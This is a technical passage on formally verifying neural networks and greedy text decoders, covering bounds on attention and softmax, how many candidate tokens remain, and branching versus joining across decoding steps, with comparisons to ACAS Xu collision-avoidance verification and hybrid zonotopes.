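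Reproducibility alone does not make a proof about real numbers hold for a program, since the program can make the same rounding error every time. The toy decoder in BF16, for example, always emits A at z = -0.2005. Reproducible arithmetic does give the verifier a definite computation to analyse. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the program's own order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

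Checking the program's source code with general software verifiers is not yet a practical alternative. On a benchmark of 912 tasks, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that most tools usually ran out of time or memory or gave no answer, and several returned wrong verdicts. ESBMC returned no wrong verdicts in its basic configuration but settled only 162 tasks.

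Jia and Rinard suggest eliminating rounding error by restricting the numbers a network may use. If all activations are multiples of a step s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is also more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. The program and the verifier then compute the same logits, and the tie rule settles exact ties the same way for both. They note that binarised networks are the extreme case of this design.

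## How many tokens remain possible after one step?

The size of the candidate set depends on how tightly a verifier can bound the logits. In the toy decoder, each logit was a linear function of z, so subtracting two of them gave their exact difference. Suppose the logits came from a deep network whose relaxations lowered every bound on a difference by 0.5. The bound on A's lead over D would fall from 0.4 to -0.1, so D would return to the candidate set. The bound on A's lead over C would fall from 0.7 to 0.2, which is still enough to exclude C.

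Current language models are transformers, a design built around attention. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published the first verification method for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They describe the attention layers as the hardest part to verify.

### Attention, one operation at a time

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text, and an attention layer updates each vector with information from other positions. It multiplies every vector by fixed weight matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value c. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the key at each position j, turns the resulting scores into weights, and averages the values:

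sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d,

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ), with the sum over all positions m,

output = Σ aⱼ cⱼ.

Here d is the number of entries in a query. Linear bounds pass through the fixed matrices exactly, but the first and last formulas multiply two quantities that both vary with the input. Because a product depends on two numbers, the verifier needs a pair of planes to enclose it, rather than the pair of lines that can enclose a ReLU, which depends on only one.

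Suppose x lies in [x₀, x₁] and y lies in [y₀, y₁]. Neither x - x₀ nor y - y₀ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either, and multiplying it out gives a lower plane:

xy ≥ y₀x + x₀y - x₀y₀.

Starting from (x - x₀)(y₁ - y) ≥ 0 gives an upper plane in the same way:

xy ≤ y₁x + x₀y - x₀y₁.

Shi and colleagues use these two planes. If x and y both range over [-1, 1], the lower plane is -x - y - 1 and the upper plane is x - y + 1. At x = y = 0, the product xy is 0, but the planes only bound it between -1 and 1.

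The planes are w²/2 apart at the centre of a square box with sides of length w. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer language model from 2019, queries and keys have 64 entries, so a score adds up 64 such products. The gap in the score at the centre is 64 × w²/2 divided by √64, or 4w². If each entry varies over a range of 0.1, the gap is 0.04, but if each varies over a range of 1, the gap is 4, which the exponential in the next step turns into a factor of about 55.

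For the softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials, their sum and the division in turn. The exponential and, for positive y, 1/y both curve upwards, so the straight line between each curve's endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Dividing by the sum means multiplying by its reciprocal, so they use the two planes again to bound that product, and a third time to bound the product of the weights and the values.

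All of these bounds are sound, but each step starts from bounds that the previous steps have already loosened. This effect appears in Shi and colleagues' experiments on small transformers that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They computed the largest distance they could prove one word's embedding could move, in any direction, without changing the label. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changed the label, which gives an upper limit on that distance. The table shows averages over ten reviews.

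| Layers | Certified distance, interval arithmetic | Certified distance, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column hardly changes with depth, which suggests the deeper models were not much more fragile. Yet from one layer to three, the linear method's certified distance fell by a factor of almost 7, and the interval method's by a factor of more than 400,000. The models had four attention computations, or heads, per layer and used vectors of 256 numbers. To tighten the bounds, Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation that transformers normally apply to their vectors. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too difficult to verify tightly.

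### Tighter bounds on the softmax

Chaining linear bounds through the exponentials, the sum and the division can give very poor results. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, found in a synthetic test that the chained upper bound on a small attention weight was at least ten times looser than a simple constant. They therefore bound the whole softmax with curved functions and convert the result to a plane only once, at the end. One of their bounds uses the logarithm of a weight,

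log a₁ = -log Σ exp(sⱼ - s₁),

which is a concave function of the scores. A tangent plane to a concave upper bound lies above it everywhere, so the plane is also a sound upper bound, and existing linear methods can use it directly.

To bound a number in a layer after the softmax, the verifier needs only the smallest possible value of Σ cⱼaⱼ, where the aⱼ are the softmax weights and each cⱼ is now a fixed coefficient. It does not need a separate bound on every weight. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes this minimum exactly when the verifier knows only an interval for each score.

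If all scores but one stay fixed, the sum either only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. With K scores, there are 2ᴷ such combinations. But once the coefficients are sorted in increasing order, some minimum puts the scores with the smallest coefficients at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits. The number of scores at their upper limits can be anything from 0 to K, so only K + 1 combinations need to be checked.

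Suppose a softmax-weighted sum has coefficients 0, 1 and 3, and each score ranges over [0, 1]. Setting the scores to 1 for the k smallest coefficients and 0 for the rest gives 1.33, 0.85, 0.89 and 1.33 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the exact minimum is 0.85. If the verifier bounds each weight separately, its lower bound on each is 0.155, and its lower bound on the sum is 0.155 × 1 + 0.155 × 3 = 0.62. This bound is loose because the second and third weights can't both be 0.155. The first weight would then have to be 0.69, but its maximum is 0.58.

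The next table compares the share of cases certified with chained linear bounds and with the newer softmax bounds. For Wei and colleagues, it lists their best variant. The perturbation is the most that any pixel, or any coordinate of a text embedding, can change.

| Source | Classifier | Perturbation | Linear bounds | Newer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | MNIST, largest network | 4/256 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
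| Wei and colleagues | MNIST, largest network | 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | film reviews, two classes | 0.14 | 31.8% | 34.0% |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | MNIST, ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | clothing images, full layer | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

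The three MNIST rows from Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi count only images that the network classifies correctly, while the clothing row counts all test images. The clothing row also covers a complete transformer layer, with attention followed by a small ReLU-type network. None of their models has more than one layer.

The gains are large for images but small for text. On the film reviews, the new bounds added at most 2.2 percentage points at any perturbation size. The softmax was probably not the main source of looseness for this classifier.

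Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can improve on their minimum using only the coefficients and the score intervals, so further progress has to come from outside the softmax step. In a tiny test network, their bound was still 0.205 away from the true minimum, and loose bounds on the values accounted for 0.157 of that gap. In one of their comparisons, α-CROWN, which adjusts its relaxations throughout the network, certified more cases, 41.0 percent against 33.7 percent.

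### Tighter bounds on the products

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the planes that enclose xy. The lower plane above touches the product along the edges x = x₀ and y = y₀ of the box. Starting from the opposite corner gives another:

xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y - x₁y₁.

When x and y both lie in [-1, 1], the two planes that bound their product from below are L₁ = -x - y - 1 and L₂ = x + y - 1. At x = y = 1 the product is 1, L₁ is -3 and L₂ is 1. At x = y = -1 the product is again 1, but L₁ is 1 and L₂ is -3. The larger of the two is always a valid lower bound, but it has a crease where the planes meet, and keeping such creases through many layers would require exponentially many planes.

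Liu and colleagues write the larger plane as

L₁ + ReLU(L₂ - L₁),

and then replace the ReLU with a line of slope α below it, as verifiers do for ordinary ReLU networks. The result is (1 - α)L₁ + αL₂, a single plane that is sound for any α between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues' choice corresponds to α = 0. One version of the new method picks 0 or 1 by DeepPoly's rule, and another uses gradient descent, as α-CROWN does.

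Liu and colleagues tested both on 1,400 problems. Their models had one to six layers and included TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. As in the first experiments, the models sorted reviews into two classes and the perturbation moved one word's embedding. With one layer, the methods performed much alike. With six, gradient descent certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the original planes did, but the average time per film review rose from 11 to 974 seconds. Liu and colleagues report these distances but not the share of cases certified at a fixed perturbation.

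Results were less encouraging in a small test on a three-layer model at a fixed perturbation. The optimised planes raised the lower bound on the winning label's lead by an average of 0.5 percent, Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds raised it by 1.2 percent, and the two together raised it by 1.6 percent.

A theoretical result also suggests that the difficulty comes from the products rather than the softmax. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that an efficient algorithm can compute the exact worst-case output of an attention head when the query is fixed, even if the keys and values vary. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case efficiently. Both problems include the softmax and differ only in whether the query varies.

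Ataei's own relaxation uses semidefinite programming to bound the products jointly. It gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, these tests perturbed the input of one head at a time, so they leave out the looseness that earlier layers would add.

None of these methods has yet bounded the next-token logits of a complete language model. The deepest models in the end-to-end tests had six layers and two possible outputs, and their layer normalization omitted the usual division by the standard deviation. By comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

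### From two classes to a vocabulary

A verifier has to bound one difference between outputs for two classes and nine for ten classes. For a vocabulary of V tokens, comparing one reference token with all the others takes V - 1 differences, or 127,999 if V is 128,000. Comparing every pair would take V(V - 1)/2 differences, about 8.2 billion for the same vocabulary. A natural reference is the token that the decoder emits at the centre of the region.

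Each difference is easy to compute from bounds on the network's last hidden vector h. The output layer has a fixed vector w(v) for each token, and the logit is ℓ(v) = w(v) · h (plus, in some models, a constant). Subtracting two logits gives

ℓ(u) - ℓ(v) = (w(u) - w(v)) · h,

which is linear in h and needs no new relaxation. If each entry hᵢ stays within rᵢ of its midpoint, the difference stays within Σ |wᵢ(u) - wᵢ(v)| rᵢ of its own midpoint. Computing this for all rivals of one reference token takes only a few times as much arithmetic as running the output layer once.

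Tracing more precise linear bounds back through the whole network requires a separate calculation for each difference. A verifier could use the interval test to remove most tokens, then do these calculations only for those that remain.

A larger vocabulary therefore adds tokens that the bounds might fail to rule out, but it does not loosen the bound on any one difference. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's tests at a perturbation of 0.02, the certified share fell from 91.6 percent with two digits to 12.9 percent with ten. Part of that fall must come from the harder task, since the ten-digit model was also less accurate on unaltered images. A classifier's proof also fails if even one competing class remains possible, whereas a text decoder's candidate set grows by one token.

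How many tokens remain possible depends on how loose the bounds are relative to the gaps between logits. For the true logits, *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a condition much like the safety margin for rounding. The greedy token stays the same between two inputs if its lead is greater than the largest change in any logit minus the smallest, whatever the vocabulary size.

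In real models, most of the vocabulary lies far below the leading token. In *Top-nσ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) plotted the logits of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a mathematics question. Most tokens formed a bell curve, with a few plausible tokens well above it and the highest logit about 10 standard deviations above the mean. They give 1.9 as a typical standard deviation, which would put the top logit about 19 above the mean. *Qrita* (2026) describes a sampling program that uses this shape to discard most of the bell curve in one pass, then searches exactly among the few hundred remaining tokens.

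These figures allow a rough estimate of the candidate set. For each rival token, the verifier computes a lower bound on the top token's lead across the region. The slack is the actual lead at the centre of the region minus this bound. It includes real variation across the region and looseness in the bounds. A rival stays in the candidate set if its logit at the centre is within the slack of the top token's logit. If the logits of 128,000 tokens follow the bell curve and every rival has the same slack, the expected numbers of candidates are as follows.

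| Slack | In standard deviations | Tokens from the bell curve that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| 11.4 | 6 | 4 |
| 13.3 | 7 | 170 |
| 15.2 | 8 | 2,900 |
| 17.1 | 9 | 20,000 |
| 19.0 | 10 | 64,000 |

These numbers exclude the few plausible tokens above the bell curve. The estimate rests on one model and an idealised curve, but it shows how suddenly the candidate set can grow. Suppose the slack is 9.5 and one layer's bounds then double in width. Even if every later operation were linear, the slack would double to 19, and the candidate set would grow from a few plausible tokens to half the vocabulary. Later attention layers would increase the slack further, because the gap between the planes that bound a product grows with the square of the box's width.

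A single operation can produce this much slack. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's one-layer classifier for the digits 0 and 1, the average lower bound on the correct digit's lead at a perturbation of 0.03 was -8.3 with linear bounds and 2.4 with the exact softmax minimum. Relaxing that one softmax therefore loosened the average bound by 10.7 logit units. At 0.05, the bounds were -74.5 and -2.1, a difference of 72.4. Logits have different scales in different models, so these numbers don't carry over directly to Llama.

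No published work seems to report how many candidate tokens remain when a language model's input varies over a region. Chu and colleagues counted near-ties for single prompts. The closest result covers the extreme case in which h can be any vector. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that could never have the highest logit. This happens, for example, when a token's output vector is an average of other tokens' vectors, because its logit is then the average of theirs. (Token E in the toy decoder failed for a similar reason.) They found very few such tokens, in only 13 of the models. If a verifier knows nothing about h, nearly the whole vocabulary therefore remains possible.

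For a single step, more computation can overcome this obstacle. The transformer is continuous up to its logits and the vocabulary is finite, so a verifier can always cut the input region into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. Halving a box's sides reduces the gap between its planes to a quarter. With small enough pieces, the verifier can exclude every token that never has the highest logit anywhere in the region.

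The number of pieces depends on the region's dimension. Halving a line segment between two latent vectors makes two pieces, while halving every side of a 32-dimensional box makes about 4.3 billion. A perturbation of just one word in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. Splitting could therefore make the candidate set nearly exact for a segment or a region with a few latent dimensions. For arbitrary perturbations of a prompt, however, the verifier has to rely mostly on tight relaxations.

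## What happens when the chosen token is fed back?

When several tokens remain in the candidate set, the decoder will feed back only one of their embeddings, but the verifier cannot determine which. It can join the candidates by enclosing all their embeddings in one set and continuing with that set, or split them by continuing from each one separately, which follows every text that might result. Joining keeps the number of sets small but can make a true property impossible to prove. Splitting avoids this problem, but the number of texts can grow exponentially.

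### Joining two embeddings

After its first step, the toy decoder has the candidate set {A, B}. Give A the embedding e = 1 and B the embedding e = -1. Suppose that only C and D can win the second step, that C is a safe token and D an unsafe one, and that D leads C by

0.5 - |e|.

The lead is -0.5 after A and also -0.5 after B, so the decoder never emits D at the second step.

A verifier that joins the embeddings 1 and -1 must enclose both in one set. The smallest convex set that contains them is the interval [-1, 1], which includes e = 0, where D leads by 0.5. No token has the embedding 0, but the verifier must keep D as a candidate, so the proof fails.

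A tighter relaxation of the second step does not help, because the verifier has already lost the necessary information before that step begins. Even the exact lower bound on |e| over [-1, 1] is 0, so D's lead can still reach 0.5.

Splitting computes the lead separately for e = 1 and e = -1. The lead is -0.5 in both cases, which proves the property.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove a general version of this failure for ReLU networks. They split a network into two parts, f₁ followed by f₂. A convex relaxation that works layer by layer must bound f₂ on the convex hull of f₁'s outputs, the smallest convex set containing them. If f₂ reaches its minimum or maximum over the hull only at points that f₁ never outputs, the bounds cannot be exact, however precisely the verifier treats each layer.

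In their example, f₁ maps a square to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin arms along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The second part computes |u₁ - 1| + |u₂ - 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this shape. But the shape's convex hull contains (1, 1), the midpoint between the tips of the arms, where the function is 0.

Mao and colleagues then ask whether relaxing several consecutive layers together helps. Relaxing the whole network at once is always exact. But for any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, they construct networks on which even the best such relaxation has an arbitrarily large error.

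In the toy decoder, a relaxation of both steps together would enclose the (e, lead) pairs (1, -0.5) and (-1, -0.5). Every point between them has a lead of -0.5, so the proof would succeed. But to find these pairs, the verifier has to evaluate the second step separately for each token, which is already splitting.

Joining sometimes loses no precision. If D led C by 0.5e - 0.8, the lead would be -0.3 after A and -1.3 after B, and its maximum over the interval would also be -0.3. A function that is linear or curves upwards always reaches its maximum over a segment at one of the ends. Joining loses precision when an unsafe token's lead peaks between the embeddings.

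In a real network, joining also gives the later layers a much wider set to bound, because the set has to reach from one word's embedding to another's. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the nearest word that changed the label was on average more than twice as far away as linear bounds could certify. Intervals make the set wider still. For two embeddings that differ in all 768 coordinates, the smallest box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two are token embeddings.

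### Keeping the condition on each branch

A verifier that splits can still lose precision if it keeps only the token and discards the condition under which the decoder emits it. The toy decoder emits A only when z is at least -0.2. Change the second step so that, after A, the unsafe token D leads C by

-0.5 - z.

The decoder chooses A first only if z is at least -0.2, and then chooses D only if z is below -0.5, so no z produces the text "A D". But if the verifier continues branch A with the original region [-1, 1], D's lead can reach 0.5, at z = -1, and the verifier does not rule out "A D". With the region [-0.2, 1], D's largest lead is -0.3, so the verifier rules out "A D".

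A verifier can soundly discard the condition an input must meet for a token to be chosen, because doing so only adds texts to the set it considers possible. The extra texts make the analysis less precise, and each one can branch again. After 20 tokens, a branch has 20 sets of conditions. A verifier that ignores them all bounds every step as though every input in the region could lead to that branch's prefix.

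In the toy decoder, the condition is a simple inequality in z. The logits of a deep network are more complicated functions, but linear bounds still give a usable condition. Wherever the decoder emits A, A's true lead over B is at least 0, so any upper bound on that lead is also at least 0. If the true lead is 0.2 + z and the verifier's upper bound is 0.3 + z, the verifier can safely restrict branch A to z ≥ -0.3. This range is slightly wider than the exact one, z ≥ -0.2, but still excludes D. A looser bound of 0.6 + z would restrict the branch only to z ≥ -0.6, making D a candidate again.

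The verifier can also use the condition without cutting the region. Within branch A, 0.2 + z is never negative. Adding any non-negative multiple of it to D's lead therefore gives an upper bound on that lead:

-0.5 - z ≤ -0.5 - z + β(0.2 + z), for every β ≥ 0.

The verifier can now maximise the right-hand side over all of [-1, 1]. With β = 0 the maximum is 0.5, as before. With β = 1 the terms in z cancel and leave -0.3, the exact answer for the branch. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that β-CROWN, an extension of α-CROWN, uses this technique when it splits a ReLU at zero, and adjusts β together with the relaxation slopes. The technique would also apply to the inequalities that select a token.

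The verifier can delete a branch if no z satisfies all of its conditions. For example, interval arithmetic left D in the toy decoder's first candidate set. A verifier that followed the branch for D would add the condition that D scores at least as high as A. Since A always scores 0.4 higher than D, no z meets that condition, and the verifier can delete the branch.

### The number of texts

If every branch has two candidate tokens at every step, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible texts after 20 steps. The verifier has to bound the next logits once for each prefix of 0 to 19 tokens, which takes 1,048,575 calculations, or about 12 days at one second each.

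If only one in ten open branches splits in two at each step, the number of branches grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Very loose bounds may not exclude any token in a 50,000-token vocabulary, in which case a single branch splits into 50,000.

| Average number of candidates per branch | Steps | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1,000 | about 21,000 |
| 1.1 | 100 | about 13,800 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
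| 2 | 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 50,000 | 100 | about 10⁴⁷⁰ |

A small change in the average number of candidate tokens per step thus greatly changes how many long texts a verifier must follow. Chu and colleagues counted an average of 1.04 to 1.07 near-tied tokens per step for single prompts. If a verifier could match that average over a whole input region, it would have to follow about 50 to 870 texts of 100 tokens. But their count corresponds to a slack of only 0.25, and relaxing a single softmax can loosen a bound by far more.

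These totals count texts that the verifier cannot exclude, and the decoder may produce far fewer. Under greedy decoding, each z produces exactly one text. If the text changes at 30 points along a line segment of latent vectors, the segment has at most 31 different texts, whatever their length. With exact conditions, the branches would divide the segment into pieces that don't overlap. Each branch would cover a shorter piece as the text grew, which would tighten its bounds and slow further branching. If the conditions are loose, the branches overlap and the verifier repeats work for the same z.

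Splitting is therefore practical only when the candidate sets stay small. For long texts and wide regions, a verifier must limit the number of branches.

### A controller that chooses among five commands

The closest problem that researchers have worked through on a realistic system involves ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid collisions. Once per second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design looks up the advisory in tables that take more than 2 gigabytes. A compressed version replaces them with 45 small ReLU networks that take about 3 megabytes.

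*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) verified the compressed version together with the motion of the aircraft. It considered two aircraft at the same altitude, for which the controller uses five of the networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A network computes a score for each advisory, and an argmin selects the advisory with the lowest score. The chosen advisory sets the drone's turn rate and determines which network runs next.

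This loop has the same structure as greedy decoding. The advisories correspond to a vocabulary of five tokens, and the controller feeds each choice back into the next step. The aircraft's positions, headings and speeds also carry over between steps, like the hidden state of a recurrent network.

Clavière and colleagues represent the possible situations as a list of pairs. Each pair consists of a box and a command. The box gives an interval for each of five numbers that describe the encounter: two for the intruder's relative position, one for its relative heading and two for the aircraft's speeds. The command is the advisory now in force. From each pair, the verifier computes the situations that are possible one second later:

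1. It bounds the equations of motion under the current command. This gives a box for the state after one second, and another that covers the whole second, so that the verifier can check for collisions in between.
2. It passes the current box through the network that the command selects, and bounds the five scores.
3. It lists every advisory that could have the lowest score and pairs each one with the new box.

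The method splits by command but discards the branch condition, so every advisory in the third step receives the whole new box, even if only part of the old box leads to that advisory.

The proof of soundness is an induction over the steps. At the start, the pairs cover every initial situation. If the true situation at some step lies in one of the pairs, the bounds on the motion contain the true state one second later, and the list of advisories includes the one the controller chooses. The true situation therefore lies in one of the new pairs. The same argument works for a text decoder. If the true prefix is on the verifier's list and the candidate set is sound, the true next prefix is on the new list.

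Each pair can produce five more, so after 20 steps a single starting pair could have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, descendants. Clavière and colleagues prevent this by limiting the length of the list. When the list is too long, the program finds the two boxes with the same command whose centres are closest together, replaces them with the smallest box that contains both, and repeats until the list is short enough. It never joins pairs with different commands, so the limit must be at least five, the number of commands. With a fixed limit, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

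The method joins the continuous part of the state and splits the discrete part. In the toy decoder, it would keep e = 1 and e = -1 separate, so the problem at e = 0 would not arise.

Clavière and colleagues tested it on encounters that begin when an intruder comes within 8,000 feet of the drone. The drone flies at a fixed 700 feet per second and the intruder at a fixed 600. They had to show that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other before the intruder leaves the 8,000-foot circle. They allowed 20 seconds for this and limited the list to five pairs.

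The possible starting positions form a circle around the drone. Joining fails here much as it does for embeddings, because a box that contains the circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft collide. The analysis therefore divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's headings into 316 ranges, and treated each of the resulting 198,764 cells separately. When a proof failed, it split the cell into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to two times.

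The analysis took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores and proved 90.3 percent of the starting situations safe. Most of the difficulty came from intruders that approached from the left or right, and the analysis proved around 75 percent of those situations safe. The remaining situations are undecided.

### Other work on closed loops

In control engineering, a closed loop is a system in which a controller's output changes its later inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already verified two simpler systems of their own, modelled on the ACAS X family. One gives vertical advisories and the other, HorizontalCAS, gives turning advisories. They also included the previous advisory in the state and trained a separate network for each possible previous advisory. Clavière and colleagues object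 that this method checks for collisions only at separate moments and could miss one in between. A text decoder has no moments between steps, so this objection does not apply to it.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) divides the whole state space into a fixed grid of cells and uses a network verifier to find the possible actions in each cell. This limits the number of cases however long the loop runs, because the analysis can reuse a cell's result whenever the loop returns to that cell. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

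Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, modified the controller to round the state to a grid before running a network, then worked backwards from collisions. For each group of collision states, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks on the corresponding grid points to check which points would have produced the command needed to reach those states. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or they reached a valid starting point.

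The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the original, unrounded networks also failed on these examples. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the controller turned it back. These failures are consistent with the earlier partial proof, because Bak and Tran allowed a much wider range of speeds and starting distances. When they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded controller safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases.

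Working backwards was also much faster than an earlier proof for HorizontalCAS. Bak and Tran report that the earlier analysis took 227 processor-hours and used 74 million cells. Their method finished in about a minute with the same fixed speeds but larger networks. The method would be hard to transfer to text, however. The aircraft's motion over one second is a linear map with an exact inverse, and the rounded state has only five numbers. A text decoder's layers generally have no simple inverse, and a grid with just ten values for each of 32 latent coordinates would have 10³² points.

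The newest closed-loop method, by Akinwande and colleagues, addresses the lost branch conditions. It unrolls the loop into one large graph and propagates linear bounds through it, so that later states remain functions of the initial state. When the bounds are too loose, their program, CLIPPER, splits either the range of a state variable at some step or the input of a ReLU at zero, and adds the corresponding condition to each resulting case. Their controllers output continuous commands, so CLIPPER never has to split on an argmax. For a text decoder, it would be natural to split on the choice of token as well.

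All of these loops run for a limited time or through a limited set of cells. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that without such a limit, the general problem is undecidable even when the controlled system is trivial. Some individual systems still allow a proof for unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses induction over the rounds of the loop, with a network verifier to check that the controller's choices in a single round are acceptable. A similar argument for a text decoder would remove the need for a maximum length T.

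### Merging branches in a text decoder

The list of pairs and the induction proof apply directly to text. The limit on the list may not, depending on what information the decoder keeps about earlier tokens. In the aircraft controller, the current state and command determine everything that follows, so the verifier can treat two histories that lead to the same state and command as one.

A recurrent decoder has a similar structure. It stores its memory of the text in a hidden state h of fixed size and updates it with each new token:

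hₜ = r(hₜ₋₁, e(yₜ₋₁)),

where r is the recurrent network. The next logits depend only on hₜ. A verifier could therefore keep pairs of a box for the hidden state and a last token, and merge all branches that share that token. With at most one pair per token, a vocabulary of 50,000 would need at most 5 million pairs over 100 steps, compared with about 10⁴⁷⁰ separate texts.

However, the merged box may be very wide. Merging works fairly well for aircraft because one command has only a small effect on the state. After one second, a strong left turn and a strong right turn leave the drone's headings just 6 degrees apart. A single word can change a hidden state much more. Suppose two branches end in "not harmful" and "very harmful". They share their last token, but their hidden states must differ for the decoder to continue each text sensibly. A box around both states also contains intermediate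 states that neither text produces, and the problem at e = 0 can recur in the hidden state.

A verifier could reduce this loss by allowing several boxes per token and joining only the closest ones, as Clavière and colleagues do. But the hidden state may have hundreds of dimensions, while the aircraft model has five, two of which were constant in their tests.

Transformers make merging harder because they have no fixed-size summary of the text. At every step, attention can use the keys and values of all earlier positions, so the information the next step depends on grows with the text. Two branches with the same last token still differ at every position where their earlier tokens differ.

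Suppose the toy decoder is a transformer with two open branches, "A C" and "B C". To merge them, the verifier has to join the embeddings of A and B, which again gives [-1, 1] for the first-position embedding e₁. If the unsafe token's lead at the third step is 0.5 - |e₁|, the merged branch fails at e₁ = 0 just as before, so merging after the second step only postpones the failure.

Merging would lose less precision if later steps depended little on the positions that differ. Suppose an attention head gives the first position a weight of at most 0.01, and that position's value ranges from -1 to 1. Merging the two possibilities then changes the head's output by at most 0.02, provided the other values and the weights stay the same. A proof would need such a bound for every head and layer at every remaining step. The weights also depend on the text, so a position with little influence now may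 matter later.

A verifier can merge branches exactly if the decoder's next logits depend only on z and the last k tokens. Branches with the same last k tokens then have the same continuation for each z, so the verifier needs at most Vᵏ branches, where V is the vocabulary size. To keep the branch conditions, it would store the union of the regions of z that lead to each merged branch. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the maximum number of branches is manageable for k = 1 but reaches 2.5 billion for k = 2.

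### Hybrid zonotopes

Joining fails in these examples because a single convex set has to include the points between the embeddings. A different response is to use a set representation that can have gaps. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + g₁ξ₁ + … + gₙξₙ,

where c is the centre, the gᵢ are fixed vectors and each factor ξᵢ ranges over [-1, 1]. Zonotopes are convex. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, add binary factors, which can only be -1 or 1, and linear equations that the factors must satisfy. The resulting set can consist of many separate convex pieces, one for each permitted combination of the binary factors.

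The toy decoder needs one binary factor b. Setting e = b gives exactly the two embeddings 1 and -1, with nothing in between. The inequalities

-0.6 + 0.4b ≤ z ≤ 0.4 + 0.6b

also keep the branch conditions. For b = 1 they say that z lies between -0.2 and 1, and for b = -1 that it lies between -1 and -0.2. (One can turn each inequality into an equation by adding another continuous factor.) A single hybrid zonotope thus records which token the decoder emits and for which z, with both tokens allowed at the tie.

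N binary factors can describe up to 2ᴺ pieces. If the same two tokens were possible at each of 20 steps, 20 binary factors could describe all 1,048,576 sequences of embeddings. Bird and colleagues developed the representation for systems that switch between modes of motion, where the exact set of reachable states can also split into exponentially many pieces. They show that the description grows only linearly with the number of steps.

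Some questions about the set remain hard to answer despite its compact description. To prove that the unsafe token never wins, a verifier can add the condition that the token's lead is at least 0 and check whether the resulting set is empty. This check is a mixed-integer program, as *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) explains. A solver may discard many combinations of the binary factors at once, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially. Listing the pieces also takes exponential time. Bird and colleagues reduce the work by using a tree to store the combinations that correspond to non-empty pieces and by removing redundant factors.

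*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies hybrid zonotopes to recurrent networks whose output becomes their next input. Such a network resembles a recurrent text decoder, except that it feeds back a continuous vector and has no argmax. The paper's sets contain pairs of an initial state and the state it leads to after t steps, which preserves the connection between the input and later outcomes.

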